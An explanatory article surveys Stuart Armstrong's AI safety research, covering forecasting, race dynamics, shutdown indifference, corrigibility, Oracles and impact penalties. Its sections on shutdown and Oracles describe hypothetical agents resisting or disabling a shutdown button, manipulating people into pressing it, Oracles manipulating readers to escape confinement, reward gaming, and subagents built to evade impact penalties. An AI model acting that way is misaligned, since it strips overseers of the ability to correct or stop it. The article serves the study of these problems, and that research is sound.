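# Stuart Armstrong: from alignment theory at Oxford to the startup Aligned AI

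## Armstrong at the Future of Humanity Institute: AI risk, forecasts and races

Stuart Armstrong is a mathematician and philosopher who works on keeping powerful artificial intelligence (AI) safe. He spent about a decade at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, before co-founding the company Aligned AI. Most of his work there was technical. He worked on designs for AI systems that people could confine, correct or switch off, and later on a theory of how a machine might learn what people value. He also wrote about more basic questions, such as why advanced AI might be dangerous, when it might arrive, and what happens if several groups compete to build it.

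Armstrong came to AI risk from pure mathematics. His Oxford doctorate was on the geometry of curved spaces, according to the Foresight Institute's profile *Stuart Armstrong*. AI Speakers Agency's *Dr. Stuart Armstrong* lists him as research director of InhibOx, a biotechnology company, for three years from 2008. The Future of Humanity Institute hired him as a technical AI safety researcher in 2011. His fellowship there ended in 2022, according to ReligionLink's *Stuart Armstrong*.

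The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 with money from the IT entrepreneur James Martin. Its staff studied the largest questions about humanity's future and did not have to teach. Sandberg (2024), one of its longest-serving researchers, recalls in the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the ethics of human enhancement took up much of the early work. AI became central around 2011, while Bostrom was writing a book on existential risk. The book's AI chapter outgrew the others and became the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute had around 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

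Sandberg, an insider, blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Ough spoke to many former staff for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* and heard complaints that the university was slow and rigid, but also that the institute had a reputation for being hard to deal with and that Bostrom spent little time on relations with the faculty.

Armstrong's field is alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. A robot vacuum cleaner shows why this is difficult. Its maker might give it one point for every gram of dust it picks up. This rule is a reward function, which scores what the machine does, and the machine tries to get the highest total it can. A machine that is good at this may tip its bag out on the carpet and start again, when the owner only wanted a clean floor. A utility function scores outcomes, such as the state of the floor at six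 o'clock. Scoring the floor would remove the incentive to empty the bag, but the machine could still shut the children out of the room all afternoon to keep the floor clean. In both cases, the machine pursues a score that only approximates what the owner wants.

### The case for worry in *Smarter Than Us*

Armstrong set out the general argument in a short popular book. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, commissioned the book and announced it in *New eBook* (2014). The argument has three premises: intelligence gives power, machines use that power for whatever goals they have been given, and people do not know how to write down goals that would be good for people. Anyone who accepts all three has to expect machines smarter than people to remake the world according to flawed goals.

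In *Smarter Than Us*, Armstrong (2014) argues that humans steer the future because of their intelligence, not their strength or speed, and that machines will steer it once they think better than people do. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this, arguing that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. For example, it attributes Donald Trump's power mainly to the hundreds of millions of people who regard the American government as legitimate, rather than to his own reasoning ability. The post adds that a person's IQ predicts income only modestly, while national averages track national outcomes closely, which suggests that much of the benefit of intelligence arises in groups.

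*Isn't intelligence overrated?*, on the website of the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the usual answer that charisma is also something brains do, so a machine with everything that separates human brains from mouse brains would have it too. This answer fits Armstrong's book, which defines intelligence very broadly, as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" in a passage listed in Goodreads' *Smarter Than Us Quotes*. On that definition, a machine that could not win people's cooperation would not count as very intelligent, and the premise becomes close to true by definition. The objection still has some force, because a system can be brilliant at mathematics and have no power at all until people start to rely on it, and how fast they do so is partly up to them.

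The premise about goals is that a machine will not improve on a bad goal merely because it is clever. Literal's *Smarter Than Us (Print)* summarizes the book's claim as being that AIs will transform the world into whatever their programming makes them prefer. Armstrong defended the underlying idea, the orthogonality thesis, in a separate 2013 paper. It holds that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, so nobody can count on a very intelligent system to behave morally.

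Eric Drexler, a colleague at the institute, also challenged the premise. Sandberg reports that Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many situations offer little need for a system with its own goals. A large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded job, might provide most of the benefits with less of the risk. If that is right, the danger comes from a design choice, not from intelligence itself. Sandberg thinks the book anticipated much of what came with large language models. But even if goal-driven systems are avoidable, as Drexler argued, companies may still build them. Developers have already built systems that complete long tasks, and the length of the software task a model can complete is one of the measures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

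The remaining difficulty is stating human values. According to the book's blurb, a good future depends on defining a "good" world precisely and describing it perfectly to a computer program, and philosophers have worked on the definition for thousands of years. A natural objection is that nobody has to write the definition because a machine can learn from examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers, and training builds a reward function from the rankings. Ough notes that Jan Leike helped create the method after a period at the institute, and that it now underlies every major language model.

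The premise is wrong if it means that someone must write out a complete theory of the good. A narrower version holds, because people's rankings cover only the situations they thought to rank, and a very capable machine would create others. A reader of Armstrong's *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* (2022) suggested filling this gap with more data, by asking people to judge the conduct of AIs much stronger than any that exist. Armstrong co-founded the company to work on whether such judgements carry over to situations unlike any in the data.

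### Predicting AI, and correcting the record

How urgent the risk from AI is depends on when such machines arrive, and in 2012 predictions ranged from a few years away to never. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined whether any of these predictions were credible. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

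Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, the year named if the predictor gave it a 50% chance, and the median expert's prediction for a group. He didn't adjust the dates of people who had forecast AI short of human level or well beyond it, reasoning that the two kinds were about equally common.

Armstrong and Sotala gave reasons to expect poor forecasts before they turned to the data. Experts judge well when they repeat similar tasks and soon learn whether they were right, but people who forecast the arrival of AI can do neither. The paper also distinguished grind, meaning work whose total a good manager can estimate, from insight. Its example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, since it is hard to see how anyone could have estimated the time to a proof. Many forecasters predicted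 the date of AI from the growth in computing power, which treats the problem as pure grind, often without arguing that no new insight was needed.

The predicted dates were scattered, and experts' dates were often fifty years apart. There was still a cluster between 16 and 25 years after the time of writing, which included 21 of the 62 predictions that the paper classed as expert and 13 of the 33 others. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. One proposed explanation was that researchers choose a date about two decades away because it is close enough to make their work matter but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong in mid-career. The data did not support another explanation, that people predict AI for the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12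 of these fell within five years of the predictor's estimated death.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the comparison between experts and everyone else was invalid because it came from a misread spreadsheet. The public data had no column recording who was an expert. One column did record how each predictor had reached a date, and exactly 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority" there. That label covered experts who gave no reasons and laymen who cited experts, while experts who gave reasons were counted in the other group. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three other people appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sent Grace a new count that sorted people by occupation. In that count, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system about as broadly able as a person.

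| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse" but thought that every group except "others" still leaned towards predicting AI in 10 to 25 years. The lean is slight for ordinary AI researchers, since nearly as many of them placed AI more than 75 years away. AGI researchers and futurists account for most of the cluster, and the groups do differ, contrary to what the 2012 paper reported. Even without the error, that paper's comparison could not have shown that experts predict no better than others. It compared the shapes of two sets of guesses, which can match even when one set is far more accurate.

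AI Impacts cleaned the collection for its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, removing duplicates, summaries of surveys, repeat predictions by one person within ten years, and entries that were not about general AI. It also added a few predictions that Wang and Potter had missed, bringing the total to 65. The median of Armstrong's single-year dates stayed at 2030. Among predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts put the median at 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. It also found that people who answer surveys give dates roughly a decade later than similar people who volunteer a prediction in public, so a collection of public statements is probably skewed toward early dates.

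*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the faulty comparison, which nobody had yet caught, but its main part is five case studies that do not depend on that comparison. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field, would have looked like the most reliable forecast of its day, but it was wildly wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, was right about a good deal, but his hostility to AI researchers made his criticism less useful than it could have been. Volunteers who checked Kurzweil's predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* found them surprisingly good, but found his own assessment of them very inaccurate. Steve Omohundro's paper, which argued that any advanced AI would have certain drives, held up better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement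 of what must happen. John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about whether computers understand anything, yielded a few testable claims, mostly criticisms of the AI work of the time. The Dartmouth and Dreyfus cases are a problem for anyone deciding whom to believe, because every reasonable test available at the time would have favoured the wrong side.

The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and in that case expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction, said 2047. Those dates are 24 and 21 years away, inside the cluster that Armstrong and Sotala had described fourteen years earlier. The bar for AGI was high, since a system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical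 occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Forecasters who build explicit models tend to name nearer dates and to change them often. One contributor to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* moved their forecast from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July, partly because of corrections to the model, and to 2035 in November.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the longest software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled human. When the survey opened, the figure was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster forecast 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still running, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Benchmarks like this provide the quick feedback that forecasters lacked in 2012, and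 this result suggests that the survey's forecasts were too low.

### Racing to the precipice

When AI arrives also depends on how hard people try to build it first, and hurrying can be dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's safety level alone.

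A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. If the other team lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), the chance of a working AI multiplied by what a rival's AI is worth to it. To win instead, it must make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of almost *s* − Δ, and a success of its own is worth 1. Overtaking therefore does not pay so long as

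*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the other team past it, and so settles on *s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

With a lead of Δ = 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The other team could overtake only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which would be worth 0.2 to it. It gains nothing by doing so, because letting the leader win is also worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%, even though neither team has become less capable. The leader has to cut safety to stay ahead because a win for the leader is now worth nothing to the other team.

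The result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues concerns what the teams know. They solved the model for teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everyone's. With two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
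| μ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the risk is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak, or sees a rival close behind, has a reason to gamble that an uninformed team lacks. Armstrong and colleagues thought this lack of information was close to the real situation in 2013, when groups knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. The paper's abstract goes further and states that danger rises the more teams know, but the paper's formulas don't support this. In the lower row, where skill counts for less and the teams dislike each other less, full disclosure is safer than letting each team know only its own capability, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion.

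More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and they seldom win in a larger field. The paper favours reducing enmity between teams through shared discoveries, joint projects and mergers. Secrecy is harder to recommend, even if one accepts the model, because it can hinder the trust that such agreements need.

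Much of the model's result depends on the assumption that each unit of safety reduces speed by a full unit. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that teams would need some safety for their systems to work in the real world at all. The model can accommodate this objection. If each unit of safety reduces speed by only half a unit, the same steps give *s* = min(1, 2Δ/*e*), and the leader with Δ = 0.2 and *e* = 1 doubles its safety from 0.2 to 0.4. The discussion also raised the idea of adding a government regulator. If the regulator can hold every team to a safety of at least 0.5, the team behind can no longer threaten to drop to zero. Under the original one-for-one trade-off, the same leader can then maintain a safety of 0.7, the legal minimum plus its own lead. Because every team's safety is at least 0.5, the chance of disaster cannot exceed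 one half, whatever the teams know about one another.

A regulator of that kind would need to know which precautions amount to a safety level of 0.5. The model assumes that any team can take more precautions if it accepts slower progress. In 2013 nobody knew how to build such precautions into a machine much cleverer than its makers, and Armstrong spent much of his time at the institute on that problem.

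## Making an AI safe without specifying human values

Armstrong's first technical proposals were safeguards for an AI whose goals might be wrong, and they did not require anyone to write down what people value. He looked for ways to make an AI indifferent to its own shutdown, to restrict it to answering questions, and to penalise it for changing the world in ways its task did not require.

### Indifference to shutdown

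In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint that it was turning against humanity. A very intelligent AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before it did anything else. Armstrong proposed adjusting the AI's utility function so that the explosion has exactly the same utility as whatever the AI would otherwise have achieved. The AI then gains nothing by disarming the explosives and will probably leave them alone, since a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail. The people making the adjustment need access to the utility function but don't need to understand it.

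In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Armstrong, applied this idea to a shutdown button. They called an AI corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, and they set five requirements for an agent with such a button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and it should neither prevent nor cause a press. Any successors it builds should also obey the button. In all other respects, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

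In their model, the agent acts, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. It has a normal utility function for its task and a shutdown utility function for switching off safely. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 from its task if nobody presses the button, and 0 from shutting down if somebody does. If a press is as likely as not, its expected utility is 5. If it can disable the button and lose only 1 unit of utility by doing so, it can expect 9, so it will disable the button. If the utility of shutdown is raised to 20, the agent instead has a reason to alarm its programmers into pressing the button.

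The remedy is a compensation term, which the agent receives on top of its shutdown utility after a press:

compensation = expected normal utility if nobody presses − expected shutdown utility if somebody does

Here the compensation is 10 − 0 = 10, so a press leaves the agent with 0 + 10 = 10, the same as carrying on. The agent therefore no longer gains by interfering with the button. If it gave up 1 unit of utility to make a press less likely, its normal utility and the compensation would both fall to 9, and it would end up with 9 whether or not the button was pressed.

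But the same arithmetic gives the agent no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a construction project. Suppose making the machines obey the button lowers the normal utility by 0.1, and machines that keep running after a shutdown lower the shutdown utility to −100. If the agent skips the work, the compensation rises to 10 − (−100) = 110, so it still gets 10 if the button is pressed. If it does the work, it gets 9.9. It will skip the work, however small the gain and however much damage the machines would do.

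The agent also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, which can give it a reason to get the button pressed. Suppose its task is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches the coin expects 5, but one that builds a small arm to press the button on tails expects 10. Heads is then the only result that leaves the button unpressed, and the compensation makes up the difference on tails. An agent that cannot reach the button might do something destructive after every bad result to make people press it.

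Soares and colleagues thought that a different treatment of counterfactuals might fix the coin problem. They were less hopeful about the machinery problem, because the compensation itself causes it. They noted that Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids the machinery problem but leads the agent to take bad gambles. The timing of the compensation matters too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that under a naive version, which compensates the agent only for what it would expect once it has reached the button, the agent can still have a reason to take a route that avoids the button.

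A shutdown button is defective if it makes an agent behave as if some event will never happen, but this behavior can be useful elsewhere. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) treated this "effective disbelief" as a separate goal, alongside removing an agent's motive to manipulate an event and moving the agent smoothly from one reward function to another.

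### Interrupting an agent while it learns

An agent can also learn from experience to avoid interruption, without any plan to resist. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. Half of its trips then earn nothing, so the average reward for a trip falls to 0.5. By interrupting the robot, people unintentionally teach it to stay indoors.

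Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's behaviour, not as part of its task. They called a learning method safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, the agent comes to act as though nobody would interrupt it again. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate how much reward each action leads to, but only Q-learning is safely interruptible as it stands. It updates its estimates using the best action available at the next step, whether or not the agent takes it, so forced actions do not distort them. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, so interruptions outdoors lower its estimate of the reward for going outside. A small change makes Sarsa safe too, by updating with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the imposed one.

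The proofs require the agent to still explore enough to learn the task, so interruptions can become certain only gradually. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers particular algorithms and holds only in the limit of long learning. The guarantee also assumes that the designers have already chosen the right reward function, but the shutdown button was meant for cases where they have not.

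### The shutdown problem in 2025 and 2026

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a theorem showing that the difficulty goes beyond one formula. The theorem, as Thorstad (2026) explains it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, applies to any agent that meets six conditions on its preferences and choices. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what happens without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one.

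Thornley's remedy is an agent with no preference between a longer run and a shorter one, so that it won't sacrifice anything to prolong its own operation. Thorstad objects that such an agent can forgo large gains. In one of his examples, an agent has two steps in which to collect coins but can get three more steps by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses it to collect more coins, but an agent trained on Thornley's principle chooses at random between the short run and the long one, and would do so even if the long run offered a thousand times as many coins.

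Hudson (2025) claims in *Corrigibility Transformation* to avoid any such loss. Hudson's agent can refuse a correction freely, so it gains nothing by blocking one by other means. For each action, its reward is what it predicts it would have earned by refusing correction, plus a small bonus if it accepts. Suppose it would earn 10 by going straight to its target and refusing shutdown, or 9 by first detouring to disable the shutdown signal. Going straight and accepting shutdown now earns 10 plus the bonus, so the agent does that. The agent cares only about its immediate reward, so it has no reason to protect its goal for later. Hudson proves that the method works for nearly any goal, but it needs an extension to cover successors, and every way of disrupting the correction channel must reduce the agent's reward at least slightly.

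In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 requirements across all environments where the agent can tamper with its reward and some catastrophes earn high rewards. The theorem covers agents that add up discounted future rewards, which Hudson's agent does not do. Nayebi's solution uses five utilities in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. The guarantee weakens as the learned versions of these utilities become less accurate. No algorithm can determine in every case whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever break the rules.

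*The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a different approach, Vincent Conitzer's proposal for an AI whose main goal is to be switched off. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might threaten people into switching it off. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) replies that an agent with access to its own off-button will press it instead.

Thorstad doubts that the danger is as great as these efforts imply, because a request to stop is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that gives human preferences even moderate weight should respond to it. This is a fair criticism of arguments that go straight from Thornley's theorem to catastrophe. It is less reassuring in the case Armstrong had in mind, an AI whose motivations people do not fully understand, because they cannot be sure that it gives human preferences enough weight. By late 2026, several designs met most of the 2015 requirements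 under stated assumptions, but *The Veto Variable* still describes designing an agent that stays indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem.

### Oracles

An AI that only answers questions, called an Oracle, seems easier to control than one that acts. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined Oracles in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). LessWrong's *Oracle AI* lists physical confinement, the choice of safe questions and the risk of social engineering among the paper's topics. Confinement alone is not enough, because even a perfectly confined Oracle can affect the world through what people do with its answers.

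Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, considered a worst case in which the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, values escape above everything else, and could give at least one answer that would lead people to release it. They proposed two designs that should be safe even then.

The counterfactual Oracle answers as if nobody will read what it writes. Suppose that people want to know a company's profit next year. The Oracle produces a number, and a random process occasionally erases it before anyone has seen it. If there is no erasure, the Oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read the number. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the real profit and rewards the Oracle for accuracy. In symbols, the reward is

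*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true profit and *o* is the answer. The score *S* could be −(*F* − *o*)², which is highest on average when the answer equals the expected profit. A manipulative answer gains the Oracle nothing, because it can influence a reader only in cases where the reward is zero anyway. Armstrong had suggested the mechanism in an earlier post, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, which describes passing an Oracle's answers through a quantum process with a tiny chance of erasing them.

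The design also deals with self-fulfilling predictions. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors and customers react to forecasts. Once a forecast is public, a company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 7.8 if the Oracle predicts 6. An Oracle rewarded for accuracy after publication would do best to predict 10.5, the only prediction that matches the resulting profit. The counterfactual Oracle learned to predict 6, the profit the company would make if nobody saw the forecast.

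The main drawback of the design is that that figure is wrong about the world in which people read it. This doesn't matter when people want a warning, since they hope to act on it and prevent what it predicts. An automatic system must also be able to score the answers. For example, asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone will test the treatment even after an erasure. The Oracle learns only from erased answers, which nobody can use, although *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) offers a variant in which the erasures happen only in the system's planning model.

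The low-bandwidth Oracle chooses from a fixed list of answers, none of which could plausibly lead anyone to release it. The list might contain the companies on a stock exchange, with the Oracle rewarded according to how well its chosen stock performs over the following week. People can use every answer, and they can ask questions that no automatic system could score. To find a promising research project, for example, they could fund the Oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the Oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

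But because people always read the answer, this design doesn't protect against self-fulfilling prophecies. Naming a stock, for example, may be enough to push up its price. The design suits questions for which publishing the answer does not change which answer is best. The list of possible answers must also be short. If five bits is the longest message that is certainly safe, the Oracle can choose among only 32 answers. Two Oracles supplying five bits each could cover 1,024, but together they might compose a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if people can check and reward the first half of the answer before asking for the second.

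### Low impact and the subagent problem

Many useful machines have to act, and for those Armstrong tried to limit the size of their effects. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, considered an AI that has the goal of making paperclips. A weak system would improve a factory, but a very powerful one might take over the Earth's resources. They kept the simple goal and subtracted a penalty:

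*U* = *u* − *μR*

Here *u* is the utility of the task, capped so that no gain can justify an enormous penalty. *R* measures the AI's impact, and *μ* sets how much impact matters.

Armstrong and Levinstein measure impact by comparing the world with one in which the AI was never switched on. They imagine that the switch-on signal travels down a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI can then estimate how the future would look if the signal had failed. In one version of *R*, it makes this estimate for billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that took over the world would find it very hard to leave all their probabilities unchanged. Accidental effects should not count, because the AI cannot predict them. For example, if it serves a capricious voter apricots for breakfast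 and this happens to swing an election, its impact is still low.

Getting useful work from such a machine is difficult. Designers could start with a very large *μ*, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI acts. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the next reduction might take the AI straight from doing nothing to causing a disaster. Defenders of later impact penalties reply that if a catastrophe takes, say, ten times as much power as any sensible plan, there is a range of settings that allows sensible plans but rules out the catastrophe.

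Armstrong and Levinstein suggested a way for low-impact AIs to produce one large, intended effect. In their example, a laser could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI, Alice, calculates the laser's horizontal coordinate, and another, Bob, calculates the vertical one. Each one's goal covers only worlds in which the other was never switched on. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks the second coordinate, so Alice can give the correct number and still have a low impact. The same is true of Bob, so both give correct coordinates and the laser hits the asteroid.

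The trick fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can see each other at work, since each would have to act on an assumption it can see is false. Each could instead learn a general concept of low impact from the worlds where the other is off, and apply it where the other is on. But the rule "nothing happens if Bob is off, and a nuclear war starts if Bob is on" fits every world where Bob is off, and Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to exclude such rules. Armstrong later claimed that solving this problem, which he called concept extrapolation, would make partial methods like these viable.

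He also found a weakness in a newer penalty, attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, one of these goals is to stand on a red button in a grid, and the agent's ability to pursue it depends on how far it is from the button. Around 2020, Armstrong argued in *Subagents and impact measures* that an agent can get round the penalty by building a second agent, called a subagent. The penalty tracks what the original agent could achieve, so the subagent can become very powerful without triggering it, provided that it keeps the original agent's prospects as they were, if necessary by holding the original agent back.

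One reply is that a capable subagent takes time to build, and the penalty may apply during construction. The incentive to build one also depends on how impact is measured. Armstrong's comparison of billions of quantities would not stop an agent from building a subagent, but it gives the agent no reason to, because it counts changes in the world no matter who causes them. Nayebi still uses a form of attainable utility preservation, but ranks it below deference and a working off-switch, so safety doesn't depend on the penalty alone.

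Naiff and Goel (2023) reviewed the proposals in *Low-impact agency* and found that low impact remained hard to define formally. Every action changes something, so a useful penalty has to pick out the changes that matter. Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures therefore checks the AI's effect on a large set of utility functions that probably includes the ones people have. Choosing that set requires at least a rough idea of what people value, which proved hard to infer from human behaviour.

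## Learning human values and extending them to new situations

An AI could try to learn what people value by watching what they do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program looks for a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. Most versions assume that people pick the best option, give or take some random error. But people also make mistakes that follow a pattern, such as underestimating how long a job will take. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that behaviour alone is not enough to separate what a person wants from the mistakes that person makes.

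### Three explanations of one choice

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function *R*, which holds what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions, mistakes included. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy, *π* = *p*(*R*), meaning what the person would do in every situation. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet instead of folding. At least three pairs of planner and reward function explain her choice:

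| Planner | Reward for calling | Reward for folding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Call |
| Anti-rational: takes the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Call |
| Indifferent: calls whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Call |

A rational Alice calls because she wants to. An anti-rational Alice calls because she wants to fold and reliably does the opposite of what she wants. An indifferent Alice calls without wanting anything. An AI trying to give Alice what she wants would help the rational Alice call and stop the anti-rational one from calling.

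Watching her for longer does not help, because the same three planner-reward pairs can fit every choice she would ever make. The rational pair assigns a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each situation. Even if the AI can already predict all her behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, it cannot rule out any reward function, because some planner connects each one to her policy. Whatever the AI then does for her, its result falls short of the best possible by at least half the largest possible shortfall under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

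### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Any pair that fits Alice's behaviour yields her policy in one short step, so no pair's program can be much shorter than the policy's. The three pairs in the table need only a few extra lines beyond the policy, so they are all close to the shortest possible.

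Program length also doesn't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. A program that picks the lowest reward is about as long as one that picks the highest, so reversing both the planner and the reward function barely changes the length. Even if a search for short programs found Alice's true preferences, it would also find a program of about the same length with the exact opposite preferences.

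Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the true pair is longer than the three in the table because it has to record Alice's biases. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A policy records what someone pays, but not how much of that price is a mistake.

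Critics have objected that the true pair of wants and reasoning might be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, since that pair produced it. They added that the same argument would stop physicists from separating the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions. Armstrong replied that physicists try to predict what happens, whereas two explanations of Alice can agree on everything she will ever do and disagree only about what she wants. The objection weakens the conjecture about length but does not deal with the reversed pair.

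The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published three reviews with the paper in 2018. One reviewer thought the result about worst-case shortfalls was close to an existing theorem and the result about simplicity was the real contribution. Another objected that the paper included no experiments with people and that existing methods perform well enough despite the ambiguity. Those methods may be good enough for copying a task people do well, but they are less help to an AI meant to improve on what people do, because such an AI has to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes.

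Later researchers have mostly fixed the planner and studied how much ambiguity remains. Even then, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), someone's behaviour fits many reward functions, which differ by a bonus that the person gains on entering a state and loses on leaving it. More varied observations can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that if actions have sufficiently different effects across the observed environments, a learned reward function will carry over to new ones, even if it doesn't exactly match the true one. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) finds that separating people's selfish rewards from their concern for others requires observing them in several groups.

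These remedies work only if the assumed planner is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that one standard planner can explain any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. If people do not choose the way that planner does, the method still returns a reward function, but it may not be theirs.

### What could settle the question

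People judge what others want and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that did not come from observation. These assumptions, which they call normative, are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational.

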